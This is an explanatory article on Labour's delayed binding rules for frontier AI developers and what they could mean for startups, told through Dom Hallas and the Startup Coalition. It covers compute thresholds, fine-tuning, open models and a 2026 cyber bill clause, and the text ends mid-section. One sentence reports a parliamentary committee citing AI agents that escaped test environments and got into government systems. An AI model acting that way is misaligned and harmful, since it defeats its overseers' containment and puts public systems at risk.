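# Dom Hallas on Labour's plan for binding rules on leading AI developers

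## Labour's pledge and Hallas's role

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, which only a small number of companies build. During the 2024 general election campaign, the UK Labour Party promised binding rules for those companies, and it won the election on 4 July. The promised law, usually called the AI bill or the frontier AI bill, had still not reached Parliament by early December 2026, and the government had never published a text.

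Dom Hallas is executive director of the Startup Coalition, which lobbies the government on behalf of British technology startups. Few of these companies train frontier models, but many build on them, so rules written for the large labs could still affect startups. Hallas has said little in public about the bill. Some of the Coalition's statements on AI rules came from his colleagues and do not necessarily reflect his views.

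### From the manifesto to the King's Speech

The pledge appears in *Kickstart economic growth*, the economy chapter of Labour's 2024 manifesto. Labour said it would make AI models safe through "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that build the most powerful ones. In the same sentence, it promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. The rest of the paragraph is mainly about a new office to help regulators speed up approvals. Labour gave no date, list of duties, or test for deciding which models counted as the most powerful.

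Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman before the election and technology secretary after it, had been more specific. Deniston, Edwards and Bond recount in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* that in February 2024 Kyle proposed a statutory code requiring companies to share test data with the government, tell it if they planned to develop systems above a certain level of capability, and run safety tests under independent oversight. By June the emphasis had moved to rules the companies had already accepted. "We would legislate to require the frontier AI labs to release their safety data," Kyle told London Tech Week, in remarks that the law firm Harbottle & Lewis reproduces in *The King's Speech and the AI Bill*. He presented this as writing the existing voluntary code into law.

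The King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's planned laws for the coming session of Parliament, took place on 17 July 2024. According to the official text, the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to "place requirements on those working to ..." the most powerful AI models.

This wording is weaker than the manifesto's in several ways. The government said it would "seek to establish" a law, which commits it only to trying. It replaced "binding regulation" with "requirements", and the word "appropriate" left ministers free to decide what sort of legislation would be enough. It also replaced the "handful of companies" with "those working to develop" such models, removing the only hint of how few firms the rules would cover.

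The layout of the official text supports the same conclusion. Most of the promised laws have the name of a bill in square brackets after them. The sentence on workers' rights, just before the one on AI, ends with the Employment Rights Bill, while the AI sentence names no bill. A few other promises, such as limits on junk food advertising, also lack one, so the omission proves little by itself. But the press had widely predicted an AI bill, and Harbottle & Lewis found only two bills under the technology department, one on data and one on cyber security. Deniston and colleagues also looked for the content of the proposed law in the government's background briefing and found nothing.

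Observers disagreed about how far the King's Speech had weakened the pledge. *King's Speech UK AI legislation plans explained* (2024), from the technology news site UKTN, described the speech as offering a path to legislation without a firm commitment to a bill. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), which researches the social effects of data and AI, welcomed the speech as confirmation of the manifesto pledge, though its director, Gaia Marcus, urged ministers to bring a bill forward as soon as practicable. Both readings can be right, because the government had kept the aim but dropped any promise of a particular bill.

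### What Kyle told the companies

Later that summer the Financial Times reported that Kyle had reassured technology companies about the coming law. Its sources were people briefed on the discussions, according to TipRanks' *UK's AI bill will be narrowly focused on most advanced models*. Iptegrity's *Whatever happened to the AI Bill?* identifies Google, Microsoft and Apple as the companies at a meeting with Kyle. The bill would not become what Kyle, according to Computing, called a "Christmas tree bill", meaning one to which everybody adds a favourite extra measure. It would be limited to making the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and turning the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, into an arm's-length body, which the state funds but ministers do not run day to day.

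For some months this plan was known only from second-hand reports, until Kyle stated both parts of it on the record at a Financial Times conference in November 2024. According to Tech Monitor, he said that the voluntary testing agreements were working but that leading developers needed a legally binding element.

At the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies agreed to let partner governments evaluate their models for risks before release. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made a different set of commitments, about their internal conduct. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper that the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wrote with academics, describes these commitments. Each company would assess the risks of its models across their lifecycle, set thresholds beyond which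 a risk was intolerable, explain how its safeguards would keep risks below those thresholds, and establish a process to follow if a model exceeded them.

None of this had legal force. AISI, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, was then part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It could test the models that companies chose to give it, develop testing methods and fund research, but it could not order a company to hand over a model, hold back a release or impose a fine. The Tony Blair Institute put AISI's allocation at £400 million to the end of the decade, compared with £10 million to prepare all the existing regulators for AI.

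A statutory footing, meaning a basis in an Act of Parliament, would have changed companies' obligations most clearly on access. A lab that refused a pre-release test would have been breaking the law rather than only going back on its word. The Seoul commitments are harder to convert. If an Act had simply copied the pledge to set out thresholds for intolerable risk, a company could have complied by publishing a very lenient threshold, unless someone else had the power to set it. The Tony Blair Institute called the Seoul commitments a good starting point but warned that not all of them would translate easily into legal duties. It advised ministers not to write existing pledges straight into an Act, and to leave technical details such as thresholds and model access to departments and expert bodies, which could revise them.

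The paper also lists ways to enforce the duties: fines, delays to a model's release, and loss of access to government contracts or to British resources such as the UK Biobank health database. It acknowledges that fines do little to change company behaviour, that most AI development happens outside the UK, and that a British ban on a release would not stop it elsewhere. It still argues for some enforcement powers in the bill as a signal, and suggests that ministers might hold them temporarily and act on evidence from AISI.

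Ministers mostly described making AISI permanent and independent. Baroness Jones, a junior minister at DSIT, spoke of giving it a "permanent remit to enhance the safety of AI", according to the law firm Steptoe's *The UK's AI Framework Still in Developmental Stages*. A minister can reorganise or close a unit inside a department, but abolishing a body that Parliament has created usually takes further legislation. The Tony Blair Institute cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a precedent. The centre was supposed to become independent but never did, and the institute judged that it lost effectiveness as a result.

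Independence is a different thing from power, though, and people who all wanted AISI "on a statutory footing" did not want the same institution. The Tony Blair Institute argued that AISI must not become a regulator, because companies cooperate with it as a trusted technical body and would be warier of one that could punish them. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* takes the opposite view, that AISI needed regulatory powers to deal with the risks of the most advanced models. Kyle's two-part plan, as reported, does not settle the matter. Under one version of it AISI would have gained a board and a founding statute and still have had to ask politely for every model. (Staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the Tony Blair Institute's paper, though the institute adds that contributing did not mean endorsing every point.)

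### Hallas and the Startup Coalition

Mike Butcher, an editor at the technology news site TechCrunch, and Jeff Lynn, co-founder of the investment platform Seedrs, set up the Coalition for a Digital Economy, or Coadec, in 2010 to lobby for startups. Lynn writes in *Start-ups are at the heart of our growth story* that they did so because founders who had no say in policy would be harmed by it. Coadec became the Startup Coalition in June 2023, and Hallas and Lynn announced the new name at an event with Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, according to FinTech Alliance's *Coadec rebrands as the Startup Coalition* (2023).

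FounderHub's profile of the group, *Get to know*, says Hallas previously worked as a civil servant in the Brexit department and at Bloomberg Philanthropies. He sits on the government's Digital Economy Council and on a trade advisory group for technology and telecoms, according to the speaker biography in London Tech Week's *Dom Hallas*. The biography also credits the Coalition with helping to design the Future Fund, a pandemic investment scheme for startups, and to rescue the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. These are the group's own claims about its influence, but records from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) confirm that it had access. They list the Coalition at a roundtable with Kyle on 14 August 2024, alongside Google, Amazon Web Services and others. The meeting took place in the summer of the two-part plan, though attendance alone does not show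 that the bill came up.

Some of the Startup Coalition's descriptions of its network give a figure of over 4,000 startups, but in evidence to Parliament on a data bill it gave the same figure for startups and investors together. Investors have their own reasons to care about regulation, since they need the companies they back to grow and find buyers.

The group's known corporate backers include Google and CoreWeave. Google supported Coadec in the years before the EU adopted its 2016 data protection law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Government policy should be to support 'disruptive innovation', says tech start-up body*. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power for AI, sponsored the Coalition's *AI Index* (Dacombe and Ali, 2026), a survey of British AI companies, and supplied its foreword. This does not establish who pays for the Coalition's work on frontier AI rules,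 and the evidence about Google is about a decade old.

The Coalition sides with large technology companies on some issues and opposes them on others. Its 2024 election manifesto, summarised in the law firm Wiggin's *Startup Coalition publishes manifesto*, described a "complicated symbiotic relationship" between startups and big tech. Vinous Ali, Hallas's deputy, later argued in a Startup Coalition paper on AI partnerships that competition regulators were putting at risk deals which large firms also want, and which bring startups capital and computing power that they could not otherwise get. In May 2026, however, the Startup Coalition (2026) urged the Competition and Markets Authority to act against bundling, where a large supplier adds a product to a package that customers already pay for and so shuts out a startup's rival product. It said this would happen next in AI services.

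The frontier bill would affect these interests differently. A large lab would have to meet the new duties directly. A startup building on that lab's model might gain from better safety information, or might lose through higher prices and later releases. Binding rules could also apply to a few British startups. In February 2024, Sifted's *AI startups stay cool as UK signals 'binding' safety requirements* named Stability AI, the London company known for image generation, as one of a handful that could be covered.

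### Where the Coalition stood before the election

Hallas's clearest statement on AI safety dates from autumn 2023, around the time of the summit. The Coalition had worked with the think tank Onward and the Tony Blair Institute on a study of what AI startups needed, with input from more than 50 founders. In the Institute's launch announcement, Hallas called the government's work on AI safety, and the summit in particular, "vital". He also asked for attention to the industry's other problems, so that Britain would "not just have the safest AI ecosystem but the best one too". The study's 13 recommendations included changes to investment tax reliefs, visas for AI talent and more computing capacity.

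His praise for safety work seems sincere, but it was easy to give because nobody was yet proposing to turn that work into legal duties for startups. The founders in the Startup Coalition's *The UK's AI Startup Roadmap* (2023) were more nervous. They welcomed the government's reliance on existing regulators for each sector, but feared that the growing concern with safety would create pressure for over-regulation. Some thought that too much emphasis on safety would make it harder to attract talent. Others worried that heavy demands for explainability, the ability to account for a model's outputs, would force companies to make their models less accurate.

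Labour's pledge was a firmer version of an idea already under discussion in the Conservative government. In February 2024 Rishi Sunak's government published its response to a consultation on AI regulation and, for the first time, accepted that voluntary commitments might not be enough for the most capable general-purpose systems. It said their developers could face "targeted binding requirements". Ministers gave no details and had no plans to legislate soon, although officials had begun drafting rules by April, according to The Star's *UK starts drafting AI regulations for most powerful models* (2024).

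Kir Nuthi, the Coalition's head of tech regulation, told Sifted that the group was pleased to see a focus on "regulator capacity, international coordination and lowering research barriers". Her quoted remarks do not mention the binding requirements for frontier developers, so they cannot count as support for those rules or opposition to them. They are evidence that the Coalition liked the rest of the package, which included £10 million to train regulators and £90 million for research hubs.

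The Startup Coalition took the same position in its manifesto for the 2024 election, *Startup Manifesto* (2024). Hallas wrote the introduction before polling day and addressed it to whoever won. On Wiggin's reading, the Coalition appeared to welcome the "balanced and pragmatic approach to regulation" then in force, and it asked for more AI talent, access to cloud computing, wider adoption and a fair outcome on copyright. Labour was promising to change that approach to regulation, at least for the companies at the frontier.

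## Which companies the rules would bind, and how they could reach startups

In *The King's Speech*, a newsletter sent to founders on the day of the May 2026 speech, Hallas counted 37 bills and draft bills and picked out seven that startups needed to care about. None of the seven is a frontier AI bill. The most relevant to AI is the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would create fast-track pilot schemes for AI and defence products. Hallas was "very pleased" with it because the Startup Coalition had lobbied for such schemes. He promised that the group would "always lean on the side of radical growth".

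Hallas does not say in the newsletter where he would draw the line between a frontier lab and other companies. He was listing the government's plans, and leaving a bill off that list doesn't show whom he thinks it should bind. He did worry that one law could accidentally hurt startups. The government wanted a voluntary digital ID for public services, and Hallas feared that it was "potentially displacing" the private firms that already check people's identities. This resembles the worry that rules aimed at the largest AI developers could impose costs or duties on startups, but his concern was about digital ID, not AI models.

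His deputy, Vinous Ali, told MPs on 16 June 2026 that AI tools were making it much easier to start a company, and that this should encourage entrepreneurship given "the right sort of safety nets and guardrails" (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). The remark is Ali's own and comes from a session on how small firms adopt AI, so it is weak evidence of what the Coalition thinks about duties on labs.

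### Where a law could draw the line

Before Labour's rules can bind a "handful of companies", the law needs a test for which companies it covers. The simplest test is a list of names. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* reports that nine companies made the voluntary testing agreements of November 2023, and an Act that only made those agreements binding could have named all nine. But a list can go out of date, and one drawn up that month would have left out DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose cheap and capable models surprised the industry just over a year later.

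Parliament could instead let a public body designate companies one at a time. It did this for digital markets in 2024, when it allowed the competition regulator to impose special duties on firms with great market power. The regulator can designate only firms with a global turnover above £25 billion or a UK turnover above £1 billion, which rules out startups.

California, New York and the EU all use a compute threshold, which means a model comes under the law once its training has used a set amount of computation. California and New York also apply a test of company size.

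| Law | Training computation | Company size |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | Above $500 million in annual revenue |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10²³ operations, a guideline figure | None |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | More than 10²⁵ operations | None |

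SB 53 applies slightly more widely than TensorFeed (2026) suggests in describing it as a law for developers above the revenue line. A smaller company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must also publish a transparency report and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only the large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a different size test, $100 million spent on computing power. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she agreed amendments that brought it close to California's law.

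The EU rules apply from a much lower threshold. Once training takes roughly 10²³ operations, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the company must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The European Commission can extend these extra duties to a model below 10²⁵ because of what it can do or how many businesses use it.

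That last power is a form of capability test, which Kyle's proposal of February 2024 also contained. Such a test tracks the danger better than a count of operations does, because it would cover a cheap model that could break into a power grid but not a huge, harmless one. However, nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists, so a company might not know whether the law applied to it until it had paid to build the model. Startups have most reason to watch this test, since an ability that only a giant lab can produce one year can be within a much smaller firm's reach a few years later.

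Ministers seem to have wanted the bill to stay well clear of today's startups. A witness told UK Parliament that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and complained that such a narrow law would do nothing about systems such as ChatGPT. The Tony Blair Institute also expected a narrow start, but wanted ministers to present the bill openly as "only one initial part" of the rules to come. Founders could reasonably find the prospect of further rules less reassuring than the bill's narrow scope.

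Fixed thresholds also reach smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. As a rough estimate, if a rented AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, crossing the American threshold costs about $140 million. Crossing the EU's systemic-risk threshold costs about $14 million, and crossing its lowest threshold costs about $140,000, which many startups could afford now. If the price of computing halved every two years, the American figure would fall to around $17 million after six years.

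A revenue floor mostly prevents this, because a firm with low revenue stays below it however cheap training becomes. But California counts the revenue of affiliates, so a startup controlled by a large group could pass $500 million without selling anything. The partnership deals that Ali defended in her Coalition paper would not normally have this effect if the larger company took a minority stake without control. The figures can also change, as California's technology department has to advise the legislature each year on whether to update its definitions.

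### How duties travel to startups

The rules could reach startups most directly through loose wording. The King's Speech of 2024 referred to "those working to develop" the most powerful models, which on a broad reading includes a contractor who cleans training data. UKTN's *Getting AI legislation right for startups must start with a shared definition*, an opinion piece from August 2024, asked whether people knew what they meant by "AI". The word "frontier" is also ambiguous. Ali told MPs that startups were "operating right at the frontier", meaning that they were quick to use new tools, and Hallas's newsletter used "frontier technologies" for the things startups might test in a pilot scheme. Both uses are normal, but an Act that relied on them would cover much of the Coalition's membership.

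American startups had this argument over SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that preceded SB 53. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that a group represented by Y Combinator, the startup investor, sent a letter calling the bill's threshold "problematic" and saying that developers should not be liable when others misuse their models. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, replied that it would affect only the biggest companies and no small startups, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*.

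Wiener had the better case on the direct duties. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and a later amendment exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning one. But the threshold does not answer a different objection from Engine, an American group that lobbies for startups. In *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork*, Engine argues that even a bill aimed at the largest models "would have rippled through the startup ecosystem", because startups build on those models.

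Engine also says that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill over these concerns, but they were at most part of his reason. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Any size threshold that reassures startups is open to that criticism.

#### Supplier contracts

The indirect effects that Engine describes would mostly reach startups through contracts. Suppose a law gives a lab 72 hours to report a serious incident, which is the limit in the RAISE Act according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. Many incidents will happen in customers' products, where the lab cannot see them. The lab would therefore have a reason to change its terms of service to make customers keep logs, report problems within, say, 24 hours, and accept liability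 if they break the usage rules. Downstream developers, which build on or modify someone else's model, would then have duties under the contract that the law did not give them. CSIS notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act place obligations only on model developers, and the new contracts would not change that.

How much this matters depends on how easily a startup can go elsewhere. One that depends on a partnership of the kind Ali defended is badly placed to haggle over terms. Ali told MPs that general-purpose language models were probably where businesses were adopting AI fastest. Elle Smith, a critic of the government's plans, puts the dependence more bluntly in an article for the website UnHerd. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says that Britain has no general-purpose developer of its own and relies on American and Chinese models. (Google DeepMind has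 its headquarters in London, but its owner is American.)

Labs can already pass on liability without a frontier law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that large developers have "far too much freedom" to shift liability to the businesses that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. This considerably weakens the argument that rules on labs would spill over to startups. If the present lack of rules lets labs push risk onto startups, a law that kept certain duties with the model's maker would leave startups better off. Ministers would have to write that protection into the bill, because a duty on the lab alone would not stop it from passing some of the cost on to startups.

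A duty on the lab can also save its customers work. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that regulating the development of models as well as their use "can lessen overall regulatory burdens", because a single regulator would deal with the design of the underlying model. As a modest example, the EU rules require makers of general-purpose models to give the companies that build on them documentation about what the models can and cannot do. Without it, each startup would have to run its own tests to find out.

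#### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data, usually to make it better at a particular job. It worries startups because a law may treat a company that changes a model as the maker of a new one, or the "provider" in EU terms. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

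**Illustrative example.** A company in Leeds has 20 staff and £3 million a year in revenue. It sells software that drafts replies to home insurance claims, and it wants to adapt an open model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The model's maker trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six times the parameters times the tokens:

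- Original training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
- The company's fine-tuning, on 500 million tokens of old letters: 6 × 70 billion × 500 million = 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations.

A third of the original figure is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, so the company has used one ten-thousandth of the computation that would make it a provider of a new model. If the maker had not disclosed its computation, the threshold under the guidelines would be a third of 10²³ operations, and the company would still be about 160 times below it. In California, which also considers revenue, the company would fall short of the compute threshold by a factor of nearly half a million. At the chip prices assumed earlier, the whole job costs about $300.

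The company could still cross the EU threshold by training on more than 5 trillion tokens, which would cost about $3 million in computing time. That is a lot for a firm of 20 people, but some startups raise that much in an early funding round. If the company crossed the threshold, its EU duties would cover only the changes it had made, and California's law would still not apply to it.

The EU Act also uses the word "provider" for companies that sell finished AI systems, so the term can mislead. If the Leeds company sells its software in the EU under its own name, it is already a provider in that sense. If the software priced health insurance instead of answering letters, the company would face the much heavier duties for "high-risk" systems, whatever the size of the underlying model. Rules about how people use AI are likely to matter more to a company like this than rules about frontier models.

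#### Restrictions on open models

The Leeds company's plan depends on a lab publishing an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. A lab that is liable for what other people do with its model has less reason to publish it, a complaint Engine made about SB 1047. Once a model is out, its maker cannot recall it or add safeguards to the copies, so people who worry about misuse want strict conditions before release. If labs stopped publishing open models, startups could keep the ones they had already downloaded but would not get new ones.

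A size threshold would protect startups less from restrictions on open models than from other rules, because the open models worth restricting are also likely to be the best ones to build on. Britain would also find these restrictions particularly hard to enforce, because many of the models are published by Chinese developers beyond the reach of a British regulator. For those models, it could enforce a rule only against the people and companies using them in Britain, including some startups. The EU has taken a softer approach, exempting open models from some of the paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk.

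### Two proposals from 2026

By autumn 2026, MPs and ministers were each working on new powers over AI developers, and they drew the scope in different ways.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had heard from Ali in June under an earlier name, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The report lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including no legal right of access to models, no mandatory incident reports, no powers to "restrict or halt deployment", and inadequate safeguards for irreversible releases. It points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. A power to halt a model would therefore require new law, whoever held it.

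The report is about frontier AI, and its examples of recent harm are AI agents that escaped test environments and got into government systems. But its summary proposes a statutory duty on "AI developers" to prevent harm and sets no threshold for computation or revenue. Nobody has yet defined "developer", so it is unclear whether the Leeds company would count as one. The first of the ten gaps the committee lists is the lack of definitions for acceptable harm and risk thresholds, which suggests that it would rather base the rules on the danger than on the size of the firm.

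Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, moved partway towards the committee's position on 30 November. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange; Liam Byrne chairs the committee that wrote the report. Burnham set out four principles: human control at every level, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI for good. He gave no size threshold when he listed them. He also said developers should concentrate their models "in the hands of good actors", which would be hard to reconcile with publishing the most capable ones for anyone to download. However, he was opening a discussion ahead of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, not presenting a bill.

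The government's own legal change was in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with the computer systems behind essential services such as energy. In a written statement on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the government would consider how the bill could protect those services from emerging threats, and wrote that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks. A week later the government tabled a new clause. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the clause is meant to find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that detailed regulations and a consultation with industry will follow.

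Smith reads the clause much more broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refused. A company could come under these powers as a "critical supplier" if, for instance, an energy firm or a data centre used its model, and Smith says this could happen with an open-weight model too. She warns that such friction reduces Britain's access to models, citing research from the Centre for the Governance of AI that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so such a law cannot have caused those delays.

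If Smith is right about the supplier route, whether the clause covers a company depends on who its customers are. The Leeds company would be out of scope while it served only insurers, but adapting a model for a power company's control room might bring it into scope, even if it still had only 20 staff. The word "critical" should exclude most startups, since an ordinary supplier's failure would not interrupt the electricity supply. The committee's proposed powers, by contrast, would apply to a lab with a dangerous model even if it had never sold anything to an essential service.

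The clause was also much closer to becoming law than the committee's recommendations. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), while ministers had not yet acted on the recommendations. Hallas's newsletter and Ali's evidence both predate the two proposals, so neither is the Coalition's response to them. The promised consultation on the cyber regulations would be an obvious place for the Coalition to respond, since startups will want to know how far down the supply chain the word "critical" extends.

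## Why the bill was delayed, 2024 to 2026

The frontier AI bill was delayed a few months at a time for more than two years, and the explanations changed over that period. Ministers gave some publicly, while unnamed Labour sources gave others to newspapers. The anonymous explanations are harder to check but not necessarily less true.

### The first postponement

Ministers left a named AI bill out of the King's Speech in July 2024 and gave no timetable for one. Observers still expected a bill before Christmas, and in November Peter Kyle said he would legislate within the next year, according to TechRepublic. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons science and technology committee, had the impression that the bill was "coming soon".

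Early in 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill until at least the summer. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* attributes that date to three Labour sources and describes ministers as wary of anything that might discourage investment in AI, particularly by American companies. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* attributes the delay to fear of a backlash from Donald Trump's new administration. These fears are related, but Kyle could do more to reassure companies, by keeping the bill narrow as he had tried to do the previous summer. A White House that disliked foreign rules for American technology might object to a narrow bill as much as to a broad one.

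Trump's presidency does not fully explain the delay. About seven months after the King's Speech, a senior Labour source said there were still "no hard proposals in terms of what the legislation looks like", Computing reports. Joe Biden had been president for most of that time. One anonymous remark is weak evidence, but ministers have never published a draft that would contradict it.

*UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025), a March note from the law firm Lewis Silkin, qualified the summer date for the bill with the words "if at all". Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, was meanwhile trying to revive his own 2023 AI bill. It was a private member's bill, which is one introduced by a parliamentarian outside the government. These bills seldom become law because ministers control most of Parliament's time.

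Giles Pratt, a partner at the law firm Freshfields, told City AM that a patchwork of existing laws would keep doing the "heavy lifting". In practice, the postponement left most startups' products subject to data protection and consumer law, as before. No public comment by Hallas on this delay or the next one is known.

### Copyright and the bigger bill

In June 2025 Kyle delayed the bill. He now wanted a more comprehensive law covering copyright as well as safety, Tech Monitor reports, citing the Guardian. It would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which sources thought might take place in May 2026.

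Copyright was then the most bitterly disputed issue in British AI policy. Developers train models on huge amounts of text, images and music, and authors, musicians and publishers wanted to control that use and be paid for it. Ministers had spent months fighting the House of Lords over this during the passage of a separate data bill. A promise to return to copyright in a later AI bill probably made that fight easier to end.

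Wanting a thorough law is a respectable reason for taking longer, but the change turned a bill for a handful of companies into one that would affect every publisher, every record label and any startup that trains a model. The result was close to the "Christmas tree bill" Kyle had told the companies he would avoid. The change also made the bill more relevant to the Startup Coalition's members, since the Coalition had asked for a fair outcome on copyright in its 2024 manifesto.

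Keir Starmer moved Kyle to the business department in September 2025, before the bill was written, and made Liz Kendall technology secretary. Two months later, a peer asked about the government's plans for AI legislation. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) gives the minister's reply: "I cannot confirm the timing of any such Bill." Kyle had promised to legislate within a year, and that year had just ended. In May 2026, the government again left a frontier AI bill out of the King's Speech.

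### Time for sandboxes

In October 2025, while the frontier bill was delayed, the government proposed a law to allow regulatory sandboxes for AI, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules. Deniston and Bickerstaff (2025), in *The UK government has announced plans to introduce regulatory sandboxes*, describe a controlled setting in which the government would temporarily suspend individual regulations.

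The scheme, called the AI Growth Lab, needed new legislation. According to Pinsent Masons, ministers did not intend to relax safety provisions, workers' protections or intellectual property rights, among other "red lines". They justified the plan partly by citing a review in which 60% of responding businesses called regulation and policy a barrier to adopting AI. Businesses that find regulation burdensome were probably more likely to respond, and the figure concerns companies that use AI, not labs that build frontier models.

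The Startup Coalition also called for sandboxes, in its AI Index of January 2026, and the Regulating for Growth Bill included them that May. Hallas told founders in his newsletter that the bill would also give regulators such as the Environment Agency a legal mandate to prioritise growth alongside their main work. He called this "very welcome", though he wanted to see how the government would measure it. He also warned that trade-offs between growth and other aims could easily undo the more radical parts of the government's programme on its way through Parliament. The newsletter did not mention the frontier AI bill.

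The sandbox plan does not conflict with a frontier bill. A government could let a startup try out a medical chatbot under relaxed rules and still require OpenAI to hand over a model for testing. But the two proposals competed for parliamentary time, and only the sandbox plan received any.

In a Commons exchange on 20 May 2026, included in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, an MP asked whether it was still good enough to rely on voluntary commitments. The minister pointed to existing rules on how people use AI, new powers over illegal content from chatbots, and AISI's expertise. The first two have little to do with testing a model before release, and the third was the voluntary arrangement the MP had complained about.

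### Burnham's ministers

Hallas wrote his newsletter during a Labour leadership crisis, and by the summer Andy Burnham was prime minister. Burnham's government abolished DSIT, the department responsible for the bill. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, got a seat at the cabinet table, and responsibility for science moved to an enlarged business department under Jonathan Reynolds.

At Labour's conference in September, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

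John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer that trains on unlicensed work may be infringing copyright, but usually the consequence is that the owners sue. A company with enough money could also buy licences. The shortage of data centres may not last either. DSIT estimated British capacity at 1.6 gigawatts in autumn 2024. Forecasts for 2030 range from 3.3 to 6.3 gigawatts, and Narayan wants more capacity.

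His argument also overlooks most of the purpose of Kyle's bill. Kyle wanted AISI to test the most powerful models, and American companies train most of those abroad. A rule that stopped anyone training a model in Britain would not affect them. In 2025 ministers cited the need to settle copyright law as a reason to wait for a bigger bill, but a year later Narayan cited the unsettled law as a reason not to have one.

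Narayan was more persuasive about defence. He told Fortune that the risks had grown and that testing was not enough, according to Stan (2026) in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*. If criminals can download a capable model from a developer in China, a testing duty on American labs will not protect a hospital's computers.

In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) sounded readier to use the law: "We will legislate wherever necessary." He argued that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws, and cited the factory inspectorate of 1833, which Britain set up after earlier laws to protect child workers had failed for lack of enforcement. But Parliament created that inspectorate by an Act, which also gave its four inspectors the right to enter mills, whereas AISI has no equivalent right to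 examine models.

The programme he announced that day did not include a frontier AI bill. In his written statement, Narayan promised plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. He also promised to extend a scheme that had used AI to find and fix 1,352 weaknesses in government software. A new AI taskforce under Lord Vallance would report to the prime minister on the rest.

Ministers looked to an international agreement for rules on the developers themselves. Burnham had told the Labour conference that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to start work on a "new global code". Narayan's reason was that no country can cut itself off from capable models, because developers distribute them openly. A code that America and China accepted would cover more of the industry than a British Act, but each government would still have to give it legal force at home. Britain might therefore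 need a bill even if the G20 agreed on a code.

### The campaign for a law, and Reynolds's reply

Critics of the delay worry most about the government's ability to respond to an emergency. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, warned that ministers lacked "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and called the voluntary commitments "imperfect and fragile", according to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*. The think tank wanted the government to gain access to information about threats from frontier AI early enough to plan for them.

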